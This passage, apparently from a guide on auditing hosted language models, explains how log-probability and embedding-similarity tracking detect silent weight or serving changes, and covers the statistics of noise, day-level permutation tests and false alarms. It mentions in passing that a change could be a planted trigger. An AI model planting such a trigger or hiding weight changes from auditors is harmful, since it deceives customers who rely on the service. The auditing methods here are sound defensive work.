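An alarm may come from a change in software or hardware rather than in the weights. Log-probability tracking flags such changes by design, because they can also affect a customer's results. B3IT's near-ties seem to depend on the serving system too. When two providers supposedly offered the same model, a near-tie at one had only 2.4 times the usual odds of being a near-tie at the other. Differences in precision and hardware probably explain part of this weak overlap, though three queries are also too few to detect many near-ties.

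An alarm also doesn't identify which weights changed, because many different weight changes can produce the same shift in a few output probabilities. The subject of the test prompts is a poor clue to what changed. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and detected the change with Wikipedia passages. Someone who saw only that alarm might have looked for a change in the model's general knowledge.

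Testers usually have to find the reason for a change outside the test, as with Together AI's changelog, but they can rule out some explanations themselves. If a service reports input token counts and a one-letter prompt suddenly uses 200 more tokens, the provider has probably added a system prompt. Testers can also run the same test on a trusted copy of the model, at several precisions and on several GPUs, to see whether any of those settings reproduces the new answers.

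Detecting a change does not show whether it is harmful. A near-tied one-token prompt can switch between two equally meaningless answers after a security fix, a planted trigger or one step of harmless fine-tuning. Even a large distance does not show damage. Gao and colleagues found some endpoints further from Meta's weights than an entirely different language model would have been, but a different model can still give good answers. Judging harm requires testing the service on the tasks people use it for.

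### Noise in similarity scores

A tester can adapt log-probability tracking to similarity judgements. An embedding service doesn't sample tokens, but its representations of the same text can still vary with batching and hardware. The tester sends the same texts repeatedly, computes the cosine similarity or the margin each time, and uses a permutation test to compare the old and new averages. The tester has to measure the noise for each service because the published figures are for log probabilities, not cosines.

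In the help-desk example, document C led document B by about 0.002. Suppose repeated measurements of this lead on an unchanged service are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.001. Noise alone would then make the tool return B about 2% of the time, so a single flipped result would be weak evidence of a weight change.

Twenty measurements before an update and twenty after it give a standard error of

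$$0.001 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 0.0003$$

for the difference between the averages. If the average lead falls from 0.002 to 0.001, the drop is more than three standard errors, so the tester can detect it even though C still comes first about 84% of the time. The margin should be measured directly, rather than estimated from the separate noise of the two cosines, because noise in the question's representation affects both and partly cancels.

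Measurements taken within the same minute may share batch conditions or a GPU, so twenty of them can agree closely with one another and still differ from twenty taken the next day. The tester should spread measurements over several days and, in the permutation test, shuffle whole days instead of individual measurements.

Searching many triplets also causes false alarms. If the service hasn't changed, about 50 of 1,000 triplets will still show a significant change at the 5% level by chance, and a search will pick out the most extreme. The simplest protection is to choose triplets with one set of measurements and test them with another.
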